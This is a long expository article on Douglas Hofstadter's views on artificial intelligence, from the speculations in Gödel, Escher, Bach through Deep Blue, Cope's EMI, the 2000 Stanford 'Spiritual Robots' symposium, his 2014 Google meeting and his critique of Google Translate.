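# Douglas Hofstadter on artificial intelligence, 1979 to the present

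## What did Gödel, Escher, Bach say about thinking machines, and which predictions failed first?

Douglas Hofstadter (born 1945) is an American cognitive scientist at Indiana University. His first book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach: An Eternal Golden Braid* (GEB, 1979), won the Pulitzer Prize and drew many of its readers into artificial intelligence (AI) research. It is a long, playful book about logic, music, drawings and brains, and its central question is how matter can come to think and to call itself "I". Hofstadter's answer implied that a machine could do so too, though he did not expect one soon. Near the end of the book, he guessed what thinking machines would be like. Two of those guesses, about chess and music, looked doubtful before the 1990s ended.

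### The argument of the book

In a 2023 podcast interview, Amy Jo Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter recalled what first motivated him as a teenager. His youngest sister, Molly, had brain damage, which made him wonder how an organ could be responsible for a person's whole self. He had also read a popular account of a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. GEB combines these two interests.

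Gödel's theorem concerned *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive all of mathematics from logic. Russell knew that self-reference leads to paradoxes, so he and Whitehead wrote rules to keep any statement from referring to itself. Gödel got around the rules by assigning a number to every symbol and using these to compute a number for every formula and proof. Under this code, a statement about formulas ("this is a proof of that") becomes a statement about a relation between numbers, which the *Principia* can express.

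Gödel then constructed a formula which, read as ordinary arithmetic, means that no number has a certain property. Read through the code, it means that this same formula has no proof in the *Principia*. (The formula contains a recipe for computing its own code number, because the numeral itself would be longer than the formula.) If the *Principia* could prove the formula, it would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, the formula has no proof, and since that is what it means, it is true.

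Hofstadter was struck that self-reference had appeared in a system designed to exclude it. Once the system could express enough about numbers, it had a second level of meaning that nobody needed to add. He thought a brain must be like this. Its molecules and neurons are inanimate and follow chemical laws, but at a higher level their activity forms patterns that stand for things, which he called symbols. A creature with a rich enough stock of symbols will have one for itself, and that self-symbol affects the activity that produced it. Hofstadter calls such a circuit a strange loop and takes it to be the source of the sense of "I". In *Chapter Two*, the science writer John Horgan summarizes this picture as matter generating minds, which in turn influence matter.

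The analogy is loose. Gödel's code is exact, whereas nobody has a code that translates neural firing into thoughts, and Gödel's formula refers to itself but presumably feels nothing. Still, the analogy gives a reason to think that a self needs no special ingredient, which is why Hofstadter sided with the believers in AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had drawn the opposite conclusion from Gödel in 1961. He argued that the mind is not a machine because a person can see that Gödel's formula is true and a machine cannot prove it. Hofstadter replied in GEB that one can add the unprovable formula as a new axiom, find another, add that, and continue, but no single rule covers all the later steps, and at some degree of complexity a person will be unable to follow them too.

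That left the question of what makes a symbol stand for anything. In the mid-1960s Hofstadter had written a program that produced English sentences by taking random paths through a grammar and filling in random words. Some sounded fairly meaningful, but he concluded that they had no meaning because the words were not tracking anything in the world. GEB introduces the question with a toy system whose symbols do have meaning. Its strings consist of hyphens and the letters p and q, and its rules can produce `--p---q-----`, but never the same string with four or six hyphens at the end. The rules do not mention addition, but every string they produce matches a true sum, which entitles a reader to take p as "plus" and q as "equals". On this view, symbols have meaning when they correspond to something systematically and reliably, whatever they are made of and however the correspondence came about.

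### Concepts by hand, or networks from data

If thinking is the interaction of symbols, a natural way to build a thinking machine is to find out how human concepts behave and write that into a program. Hofstadter took this approach in GEB, where he sketched a program for Bongard problems. In these visual puzzles, created by the Russian computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, the solver must find a property shared by all the pictures on the left and none on the right. In Hodges's reconstruction (*Bongard Problems*, 2026), the program would first label simple features such as curves and right angles, then describe relations between them, then look for regularities among its own descriptions. Its hypotheses would stay tentative, and an idea that nearly fitted could "slip" to a neighbouring concept in a network of linked terms.

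Copycat, which Hofstadter and his doctoral student Melanie Mitchell built in the 1980s, put this into practice in a much smaller world, the alphabet. It solves puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what does xyz become?" The obvious rule is to replace the last letter by its successor, but in Copycat's alphabet z has no successor, and the program may not circle back to a. On most runs it answers xyd, using the rule "replace the last letter by d". Occasionally it finds a better answer, wyz. Because abc starts at the first letter of the alphabet and xyz ends at the last, a can correspond to z. The rule is then reversed, so Copycat replaces the leftmost letter by its predecessor, changing x to w.

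Copycat reaches its answer without a master plan. Many small routines run in a partly random order, each proposing or breaking up a link between letters, while a network of concepts ("successor", "first", "leftmost") determines which slippages come easily. When the links fit together badly, a quantity called temperature is high and makes the choices more random. It falls as a coherent reading forms. Hofstadter saw the puzzle as a small example of thought in general, because he holds that the core of thinking is analogy-making, or seeing that two different situations share an essence. But Copycat had only a few dozen concepts, all entered by hand, and no one extended the method to anything like the range of ordinary language.

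The systems that did reach that range came from a different tradition, that of neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple units with adjustable numerical connections, called weights. Its builders show it examples, measure its errors, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the weights so that the errors shrink. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. To write, it predicts a word or a piece of a word, adds that to the text, and predicts again. Whatever concepts it has are patterns of numbers spread over many units, formed through training rather than written in by its builders.

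Hodges finds echoes of GEB in such systems. For instance, the book's proposed network of linked terms resembles the numerical codes that modern networks learn for words, in which related words lie close together. The two have similar functions, but modern networks arrived at theirs in a way quite different from any Hofstadter had in mind. He told Kim in 2023 that he would never have expected depth from a network whose signals run only one way. Hodges has a better point about the common charge that language models "only" match patterns. GEB doesn't support separating pattern recognition from thinking, since Hofstadter called his imagined program a "pattern-recognizer" and placed the skill of solving Bongard problems very near the core of intelligence.

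### Ten speculations

Hofstadter closed his chapter on the prospects of AI with "Ten Questions and Speculations", which he offered as personal opinions that might well change. Several follow from the thesis that minds emerge from mindless parts. He wrote that nobody would program emotions into a machine explicitly, for instance by writing a "falling-in-love" subroutine, because they would arise as by-products of its organisation. He thought that anyone who could see all the way to the bottom of an AI program would find only trivial operations and no "heart". Both predictions fit the systems of 2026, whose basic operations are multiplication and addition, though it is an open question whether they have emotions at all. He also guessed that a thinking computer might not add fast, since its thoughts might not have access to the speed of its hardware, just as ours have no access to the workings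 of our neurons. The first widely used language models fit this guess. They were bad at long multiplication even though they ran on chips that did trillions of sums a second, and developers ended up giving them calculators.

Hofstadter did worse at predicting whether people could adjust an intelligent program. He said no one would be able to reach into its memory to make it smarter or more interested in baseball, or tune it to act like you, like me, or like someone halfway between us. He thought it would rely on the constancy of its memories and so couldn't switch personalities. He was right that no single spot holds the program's "IQ", but language models change character on request, and researchers can make a model more flattering or make it keep bringing up one subject by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity.

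Hofstadter expected AI programs to differ from people more than most people differ from one another, mainly because the programs would have different bodies or none, and this prediction has held up. He answered "Sort of" to the question of whether building an intelligent program would teach us what intelligence, consciousness, free will and "I" are. So far even that seems too optimistic. Engineers built large language models without a settled theory of these things, and researchers still have to analyze finished models to learn how they work.

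Hofstadter wrote "I don't know" in answer to whether AI programs would ever become "superintelligent". He doubted that people could understand or relate to such a program, or even that the concept made sense. He argued that human intelligence is closely tied to the speed of human thought. If our reflexes had been ten times faster or slower, we might have formed quite different concepts, and a creature with a radically different view of the world might have few points of contact with us. He treated superintelligence as a puzzle about comprehension and did not suggest that it was dangerous. This fits his recollection in 2023, when he told Kim that he had pictured machines slowly approaching human level over hundreds of years and had never imagined them passing it.

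Hofstadter's answer, "I don't know," cannot turn out false, and his worry about points of contact is still serious. His doubt about whether the concept of superintelligence makes sense has held up less well, now that AI companies name superintelligence as a goal and argue in public about how to control it. The doubt weakened partly because machines passed people in one field after another, while Hofstadter had discussed intelligence as something that would arrive whole. Chess was the first field where this counted against his predictions.

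### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asked, "Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone?" and speculated that the answer was "No." Some programs might beat anyone at chess, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might say that they were bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He based this on the book's thesis that real intelligence needs the ability to "jump out of the system", or look at a task from outside. A program that could do so would not confine itself to chess.

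For the idea that winning at chess takes real intelligence, Hofstadter relied on his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). A chess position offers some thirty legal moves, so looking six turns ahead means considering roughly 700 million positions, and looking twelve ahead means about 500 million billion. Experiments showed that human experts examine only a few moves, because they recognise a configuration as a certain kind of position that calls for a certain kind of strategy. Hearst argued that programs without this ability to see patterns and apply abstract concepts would never reach the level of the best players. The evidence at the time supported him. Hearst (1977), in *Man and machine*, opened his chapter with Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer champion within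 ten years and a 1975 verdict that the programs were still "trivial opponents for master players".

Hearst had shown how people cope with the explosion of possibilities. The further claim that a machine must cope in the same way was wrong. Brute-force search, which checks very many possibilities fast, improved with every generation of chips. A program can also stop examining a move once it has found one good reply to it, and at best this shortcut cuts the number of possibilities to check to around the square root of the full number. Looking twelve turns ahead then takes about as much work as looking six turns ahead did without it. In 1984 a panel of experts still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Five years later, two machines from Carnegie Mellon University each beat a respected grandmaster, and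 IBM took up the challenge.

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, according to Chabris's *Brave New Chess World*. Time reported that the 1997 machine examined 200 million positions a second. James Somers's profile of Hofstadter, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), gives a peak of 330 million, compared with the few dozen positions Kasparov could consider before a move.

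In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written in the months between Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov, the New York University computer scientist Davis showed how little knowledge the program needed. Deep Blue had no concept of strategies or forks. It could not have answered what checkmate is, or whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis judged Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved", but added that in a deeper sense Hofstadter was right, since Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping outside the game to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. A year later that advantage was not enough for Kasparov to win. Davis had allowed for this, and held that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. That may well be true of reasoners in general, but the speculation in GEB was about who would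 win at chess.

Hofstadter was not alone in underestimating chess computers. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that he told an AI class after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. During that match, The Spokesman-Review reported, Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared this to flying without flapping one's wings. Much later, in the profile that The Dish excerpted, he was still asking "so what?", because Deep Blue's play explains nothing about how Kasparov understands a board. At a meeting at Google in 2014, he called himself "dead wrong" about chess.

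The "so what?" is fair as a complaint about what the machine taught psychologists, but the forecast was still wrong. Hofstadter had held that chess at this level required general intelligence, and a machine without any had played it. He could either credit the machine with intelligence or drop the requirement, and he did the latter. This was easy with chess, because he did not think human dignity depended much on it. He had already played a computer's mazurka at his piano when he told a reporter that same February that music and literature were different, and that he would find it "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level.

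### Music

The first of the ten questions was whether a computer program would ever write beautiful music, and Hofstadter speculated, "Yes, but not soon." He argued that music is a language of emotions, and that a program that composed as Chopin or Bach did would have to wander the world, feel its way through life, and know grief and hope. He called it "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to imagine a mass-produced twenty-dollar "music box" turning out the pieces they might have written had they lived longer. He did allow that programs could produce forgeries, which would be shallow imitations of the syntax of earlier music.

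In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across a book by David Cope, a music professor at Santa Cruz who had been working since 1981 on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI, later "Emmy"). The book contained a mazurka by EMI in the style of Chopin. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter describes playing it through several times with growing confusion. He noticed a few glitches, but the piece was new and felt nostalgic and somewhat Polish to him. If someone had told him that a person wrote it, he would not have doubted that it expressed something.

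Hofstadter sums up EMI's method as chopping up and reassembling. Given a set of pieces by one composer, the program picks out recurring structures, cuts the music into fragments and joins them in a new order under two constraints. Each voice must flow from one fragment to the next much as voices do in the originals, and each fragment must sit at a point in the new piece similar to the one it came from. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the shapes must interlock and the picture must also make sense. He found nothing very new in these principles and would have ignored the program had he only read about it, but hearing its music troubled him.

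Hofstadter then tested other listeners on a lecture tour of the United States and Canada. He had short pieces played, at least one by Bach and one by EMI, and asked the audience to vote on which was the real Bach. About two thirds usually got it right, and the third who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, he used one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all the composition and theory teachers mistook EMI's for Chopin's. A student, Kala Pierson, later wrote to him that there was "a collective gasp" when he gave the answer.

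The Eastman vote was a weak experiment. It was a single show of hands on one pair of pieces, the Chopin was little known, and a human pianist played both, so any warmth in the performance came from a person. The Bach votes suggest that audiences as a whole could hear a difference, though not reliably. EMI didn't refute all of GEB's speculation. It imitated existing styles, which GEB had allowed that a program might do, and produced no new kind of beauty. But Hofstadter had called such forgeries shallow, and trained musicians at Eastman had preferred one to the original. EMI also produced a "tenth sonata" by Prokofiev, who had died before completing his own. This is very nearly what GEB had said the music box could not do. Hofstadter thought Cope's talk of completing unfinished works came close to blasphemy. The price has since fallen to the music box's level too, with companies such as Suno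 selling songs that neural networks make to order for a monthly fee below twenty dollars.

Hofstadter wrote that he had met nothing more thought-provoking in twenty years of AI work than Cope's book about the program, also called *Experiments in Musical Intelligence*. In the same comment, which appears in The Atlas Society's *What They're Saying* (2010), he said he admired Cope's achievement but did not share his view of creativity. According to the catalogue entry for *Musical Composition Part 4*, he organised five public symposia at Stanford in the fall of 1997 on whether computers were approaching human creativity, and devoted one to EMI, with Cope and the philosopher Daniel Dennett among the speakers.

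Hofstadter could say, as he had about chess, that composing in Chopin's style had turned out not to need a soul. He saw that this would mean giving up far more, and *Sounds Like Bach* lists three "causes for pessimism": Chopin is a lot shallower than he had ever thought, or music is, or the human mind is. He was troubled that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce music that moved him to the core, though the idea that people might be machines had never bothered him.

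Hofstadter's fullest reply is the essay "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—and Doing My Best Not to Flinch", which appeared in a 2002 collection on creativity. He wrote that the fall of chess to computers had lowered human dignity no more than the fall of arithmetic had, and showed only that chess was more mechanical than people had realised. He restated his belief that brains are very complex machines and that their material is irrelevant, so silicon could support thought, emotion and a first-person awareness of the world. But he expected genuine artificial intelligence only when new hardware had the same degree of complexity as the brain and the same general kind of mental architecture. He did not expect full human intelligence to come from "something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain".

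Hofstadter said he took it on faith that full human intelligence requires something as complex as a brain. This belief claimed less than his failed predictions had, since it allowed that a simpler machine might master chess or even compose mazurkas. He did not say how to measure complexity, which matters for large language models because the design of such a network fits on a few pages, while the trained network can contain hundreds of billions of weights.

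## Why did he bring Kurzweil and his critics together in 2000, and what did he make of their forecasts?

Hofstadter believed that a mind needs something about as complex as a brain, but that didn't settle how soon engineers might build one. At the end of the 1990s, two respected technologists predicted that computers would overtake people by about the middle of the new century. They were Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind and published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Hofstadter doubted their prediction, but Deep Blue and EMI had shaken his confidence about what machines couldn't do. He organised two symposia to hear people debate such forecasts, at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford University on 1 April 2000.

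### The case for a date

Both forecasts relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand and twenty by about a million, so steady doubling reaches a distant target sooner than most people would guess. The target in both forecasts was the computing power of the brain. Kurzweil estimated this at 20 million billion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected a thousand-dollar computer to reach that figure around 2020, and machines to have the full range of human intelligence by 2029, once the software had caught up.

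Machines would then "soar past" us, Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *A singularity q + a*, because the technology would keep accelerating and machines can share what they know instantly. He forecasts that this will lead to the singularity in 2045, when self-improving machines pass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow. By then he expects people to have connected their brains to computers and become a billion times more intelligent.

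Moravec measured the brain differently, by asking how much computing the most efficient code would need to do the same job as a piece of nervous system, such as the few hundred neurons that detect an edge in an image. He told the Stanford audience that, by this measure, a computer running 1,000 million instructions a second was about level with a guppy. *Robot* put the human brain at a hundred thousand times that, which is about seventeen doublings, or a little over thirty years at the pace of Moore's law. Meanwhile, he expected household robots to advance through stages resembling animal evolution. Lizard-like machines would run fixed programs by around 2010, and mouse-like ones would learn from good and bad results ten years later. Their successors would rehearse actions in a simulated world, and only the last generation would reason abstractly. Metanexus' *How Deep is Blue?*, an article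 from soon after the symposium, gives 2050 as Moravec's date for robots surpassing us.

Moravec got the order wrong. Language models could discuss philosophy before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

The weak point in both forecasts was the step from hardware to intelligence, since a computer as fast as a brain still needs a suitable program. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome the problems of software without further, unforeseen intellectual achievements. Melanie Mitchell has similarly objected that ideas about how intelligence works were not growing exponentially. At Stanford, John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which had taken billions of dollars over five decades and still didn't work because, he thought, the theory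 wasn't good enough. Kurzweil had said in his talk that something like Moore's law applied to software too, but when Holland asked about this, Kurzweil mentioned only better tools for programmers.

A better answer came up that afternoon in an exchange about something else. John Koza, who invented genetic programming, in which programs compete and recombine over many generations, said that evolving a program to do roughly what a brain does in one second took a million billion operations, or months on an ordinary computer. He saw this as a huge barrier. Kurzweil pointed out that once a program has learned a skill, anyone can copy it. Builders of large language models likewise use enormous amounts of computing to train one network, then run as many copies as they like. Because the network learns, faster hardware leads to better software, even without the theory of intelligence that Holland thought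 necessary. Lanier also had a point, since researchers had to invent better network designs and training methods too.

### The afternoon at Stanford

The symposium was called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Its announcement survives in a message from the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000), *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The announcement describes the forecasters' scenarios as "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking", but adds that their books are not the work of crackpots and that leading newspapers had often reviewed them favourably. It raises the question of whether our children or grandchildren will be the last generation to experience "the human condition". An eyewitness report, The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), estimates that between 700 and 800 people came.

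Hofstadter said that he had stacked the panel. He had invited nobody who thinks that intelligence requires a biological brain, because he did not want to spend the afternoon on whether machines could ever be conscious. One cartoon from his introduction showed a fish scoffing at the idea of life out of water while a frog hopped onto land just outside the picture. In a companion cartoon, a scientist scoffed at the idea of thinking silicon, and a robot replaced the frog. The choice of guests suited Hofstadter, who already accepted machine minds in principle and wanted to know how soon they might come and what they would do to us. But because he had excluded people who reject that principle, the panel's agreement on it was not evidence for it.

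The sharpest dispute about the consequences was between Bill Joy and Ralph Merkle. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had just published a warning in Wired about technologies that copy themselves. An engineered germ or a microscopic robot can multiply after its release, and Joy thought making one might soon take little more than knowledge and a basement. If so, a few murderous people could endanger everyone. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment. He suggested arms-control treaties and their inspections as a model but gave few details.

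Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, replied that if responsible people didn't develop these things first, others would. He described a safeguard called the broadcast architecture, in which microscopic machines receive their instructions from outside instead of carrying all of them, so they can't get out of control on their own. Joy asked whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle "fudged" his reply, according to The Integrity Papers, whose writer clearly sympathised with Joy. Joy's question was a good one, because developing the technology first makes people safer only if defence can keep up with attack. The broadcast design guards against accidents but not against somebody who deliberately builds a machine without it.

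Moravec thought defence would keep up with new threats. He noted that living things had evolved immune systems after pathogens appeared, and that societies had learned to live with dynamite even though anyone could find out how to make it. He put the chance of stopping the new technologies at "essentially zero", because even a tiny improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development. Half an hour later, he conceded that pursuing everything at full speed was probably naive.

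Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, was the only speaker to answer the question in the title directly, and his answer was "no way" (Kelly 2000, *Spiritual Robots*). He argued that new species rarely replace old ones and usually fit in among them. He held up a pocket calculator, which was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room and threatened nobody because it was so unlike a person. He expected machine minds to come in a million specialised kinds. In his written version, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he added that people are far more likely to redefine themselves than to disappear. But his argument depends on machines staying specialised, and a single language model can translate, write programs and draft contracts. He also left out the many species that humans have displaced.

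The eighth guest, the astronomer Frank Drake, spoke about the search for intelligence on other planets.

Hofstadter told Integrity Papers afterwards that he had heard nothing new. Its report says he was looking for a "grail", a theory that would make sense of scientific discoveries and human experience together, which sounds grander than anything in the announcement. It gives his real question for the day as who "we" will be in 2093. He wanted to know whether the minds that came after us would count as our continuation or our replacement. Kelly came closest to this when he predicted a "100-year identity crisis", in which people would keep asking the question, but he did not try to answer it.

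### Good food and bad

Hofstadter was still undecided when Metanexus interviewed him soon afterwards. He said that some of the claims seemed to "emanate straight from Cloud Cuckooland". But he thought that the emergence of life and consciousness from lifeless matter, which was also surprising, was a powerful reason not to dismiss them. He suspected that computing power alone would not be enough, and he had been cheered to read that IBM was building a supercomputer that would need a full year to simulate the folding of one protein.

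This turned out to be little reassurance. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network trained on known protein structures, predicted the final shapes of many proteins with close to experimental accuracy, without simulating how they fold. Chess programs had similarly succeeded through brute-force search, without imitating human thinking. The difficulty of imitating a natural process step by step is a poor guide to how hard it is to get the same result another way.

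Hofstadter set out his philosophical reservations in an essay, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity". In May 2006 he took his doubts to the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford that Kurzweil had helped to found, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. *Short Attention Span Theater* (2006), a blog post by an audience member, describes him using his own cartoons against Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds to computers. Another attendee, in *Is the singularity near?* (2006), thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. Short Distance Ahead's *The Year Was 2006*, an essay written with AI assistance, quotes him as saying he would be "very surprised if anything remotely like this" happened within 100 to 200 years. If it did, he wondered whether people would become "animals in the zoo", go extinct,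 or coexist with the machines like ants. So by then he could picture machines surpassing people, whereas GEB had answered "I don't know" to the question of whether they would.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (2008) recalled him attacking the idea that an exponential curve has a "knee", a point where it turns sharply upwards. Kurzweil often said that technology had reached this point. But if a quantity doubles every two years, a graph of any twenty-year stretch, drawn to fit the page, has the same shape, with the bend in the same place, so the knee comes from the choice of scale. The objection is correct and removes one reason for thinking that our own time is special, but it doesn't affect Kurzweil's dates, which depend on when the curve crosses his estimate of the brain's computing power.

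In an interview with Greg Ross for *American Scientist*, Hofstadter compared the mixture of ideas in Kurzweil's and Moravec's books to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody can tell which is which. Some of the ideas are easier to judge now. The predictions that computing would keep growing and that machines would learn to handle language at a human level within a few decades were sound. Kurzweil's prediction that people will have blood-cell-sized robots in their brains in the 2030s still seems implausible.

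In a September 2007 interview, published as *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I Am a Strange Loop"* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder, 2008), Hofstadter said he would have been "extremely upset" if AI had come anywhere near human intelligence in thirty years, because that would have made him fear that our minds were not deep. He was very glad that AI was still a long way from that level, and preferred a world where computers were "very very stupid". He considered this a kind of optimism and called Kurzweil's vision deeply pessimistic about the human mind.

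He could not object to uploading in principle, because in the same interview he called the soul a pattern that different media can carry. Part of his complaint was that Kurzweil's plan required no understanding of how the mind works. Tiny robots would record a brain's wiring, and a computer would run the resulting table of data. He also thought such a world would end human life as we know it. He doubted it would come for "centuries, at least", though he added that he didn't know and was no futurologist.

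Hofstadter also told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil was terrified of death and that this clouded his scientific judgment. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false. The same suspicion applies to Hofstadter, who believed AI was far away and had just said how much he wanted it to be.

Kurzweil usually answered sceptics by listing things they had said computers would never do and that computers now did. The New Atlantis (2009) reports him doing this at that year's Singularity Summit, where he also answered the "argument from incredulity", which treats the strangeness of a forecast as evidence against it. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution* he says that expert opinion had been moving towards his own forecast, which had always been 2029. He recalls that a poll at the Stanford conference on his 1999 book produced a consensus of hundreds of years, with a quarter of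 the experts saying never, and that a meeting at Dartmouth in 2006 settled on fifty years.

Kurzweil may not remember the conference exactly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that Stanford "got very alarmed" and held it in response, but the organiser was Hofstadter, a professor from Indiana who was himself worried. The Integrity Papers also give a long account of the day without mentioning a poll. Kurzweil is right about the trend, though. In late 2026 his date is an ordinary forecast at the leading AI companies, where hardly anyone would say centuries.

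### "Terrified" at Google

Kurzweil joined Google in 2012 to work on language understanding. In May 2014 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who helped lead the company's work on machine intelligence, arranged for about twenty of its engineers to meet Hofstadter. Mitchell also attended, and describes the meeting in the prologue to *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Several engineers said that reading GEB when they were young had drawn them to AI, but Hofstadter told them he was "terrified".

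Mitchell took most of her quotations from a later interview with him, though she writes that they accurately capture the content and tone of what he said at the meeting. They are therefore good evidence of what he thought in 2014, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the engineers heard. He was still "very skeptical" of the singularity, but he had begun to consider that Kurzweil and the others might be wrong only about the timing. He said people might think nothing was happening until computers were suddenly smarter than they were. He did not want his children to be "left in the dust", and he was horrified that people were rushing ahead "blindly and deliriously".

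The engineers looked mystified. Several expected human-level AI within thirty years and saw nothing terrible in it. Mitchell was also confused, because she thought it would take more than a century. After talking to Hofstadter, she concluded that he feared intelligence, creativity and perhaps even consciousness would prove too easy to produce, not that machines would become too smart, invasive or malicious. He was afraid that a "bag of tricks" could account for what he valued most in people. He told her that if a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's and Bach's, it would destroy his sense of what humanity is about.

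Much of what he had said before supports Mitchell's reading. He had told Metanexus that he would be "devastated" if a computer produced a new Salinger novel as good as *The Catcher in the Rye* just by throwing patterns together. But her account is too narrow, because she also quotes him worrying about computers that are smarter than us and about people becoming "relics". She has since said that he feared Kurzweil's scenario might happen. These were separate fears. If human-level AI turned out to need a machine as intricate as the brain, he could go on believing in the depth of Chopin's music, but the machine might still far surpass his children.

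## What did his tests of Google Translate and GPT-3 show?

In the eight years after his meeting with the Google engineers, Hofstadter tested two much-praised language programs and judged both hollow despite their fluency. One was Google Translate, which Google had rebuilt around neural networks in 2016. The other was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

### Three passages for Google Translate

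Hofstadter had spent a year translating *Eugene Onegin*, Pushkin's Russian novel in verse, into English verse, and he wrote that he would feel "immense, permanent sadness" if machines made human translators obsolete. For *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay in The Atlantic, he had the program translate short passages from English into French and from German and Chinese into English, then compared the results with his own translations.

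The first passage described a couple who have two of everything in their house: "his car and her car, his towels and her towels", and two libraries, his and hers. French possessives agree with the thing owned rather than showing the owner's sex, as English ones do. *Voiture* (car) is feminine, so both cars become *sa voiture*. Google Translate produced *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which reads as if one car were listed twice. It made the same mistake with the towels, and it translated "hers" as the plural *les siennes*, though she has only one library.

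Each *sa* is correct French, so better grammar would not have helped. A translator needs some knowledge of couples to see that the remark is about a man and a woman who own matching things. The translator then has to indicate the owner's sex, which *sa* does not show, for instance by writing *sa voiture à lui* and *sa voiture à elle*.

The German passage described nationalist professors after the First World War who wanted to protect the universities from *die "Ungeraden"*, literally the odd or uneven ones. Google Translate used "odd", while Hofstadter chose "undesirables". Google's version also failed to convey that some of the excluded scholars were women. This test was harder to interpret than the French one. A reader commenting on Mair's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that an unusual spelling in the German could have made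 the program take a noun for a verb. Another thought that Hofstadter's "undesirables" spoiled a pun.

The Chinese passage came from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang, whose husband, Qian Zhongshu, had just joined a committee that was translating Mao's works. Google's translation, which appears in full in the excerpt *South Study Walking*, described Qian as a graduate student, when he was supervising graduate students. Part of his name means "book", and Google translated it that way, producing "the book of fear in the book said to me". Qian tells his wife that a friend expects him to become a *nan shufang xingzou*, which Google translated as "South study walking".

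Hofstadter did not know the phrase either. He searched for it on Google, struggled through some Chinese web pages, and learned that it was a Qing-dynasty title for a scholar who helped the emperor write official statements in the south study of the palace. He settled on the translation "South Study special aide". When he gave Google Translate the opening of the page that had helped him, in the translation an eighteenth-century emperor set up "military aircraft".

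He concluded that the program processed words without understanding the ideas behind them. It had statistics relating words to other words, but it "doesn't even know that words stand for things". He attributed the impression that it understood to the Eliza effect, people's habit of reading understanding into a program's fluent words. Eliza was a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist by manipulating phrases, and many users felt it understood their innermost feelings.

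A friend suggested that with a database a million or a billion times bigger, Google Translate would translate anything almost perfectly. Hofstadter disagreed, because he thought more data would not supply ideas. He repeated that in principle machines could think, but said they would translate novels and jokes admirably only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people. He believed this was "extremely far away", or at least he "fervently" hoped so.

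### Wings and gist

This was a small experiment. Hofstadter picked the passages, called the first one a trap, and judged the translations himself. He showed that the program could miss the whole point of a simple scene, but not how often it did so. He could also only guess at the reasons, as a doctoral student in language processing complained in a comment at Language Log. The student added that Google's newer design was meant to capture the meaning of whole sentences.

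Mair, a scholar of Chinese, thought Hofstadter had set the wrong standard. He wrote that nobody in their right mind expects a machine to match a skilled human translator, and that Google Translate is useful because it gives the gist of a text in an unfamiliar language. It did not always do so in 2018, when a commenter in Taiwan tried it on a restaurant review and could not tell whether the reviewer liked the place. But Hofstadter was disputing the belief that such programs understand language, and a program can be useful without understanding it.

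The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit (2018) attacked Hofstadter's argument in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI*. He compared the complaint that Google Translate merely processes text to a complaint that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, an image Hofstadter had used about Deep Blue. Shallit argued that the quality of the translation is what matters. He also doubted that a translator needs human experience, since he could translate a passage about war without having been in a war. A commenter replied that Hofstadter was asking how intelligent the translator is, and defined intelligence as making analogies, noticing patterns and having fluid concepts. Shallit found this definition too vague to test.

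They were partly addressing different claims, because the essay makes two. The first is that Google Translate had no ideas in 2018, which good output alone could not refute. The second is a forecast that machines won't translate well until they have ideas, emotions and experiences, and the quality of translations bears directly on it.
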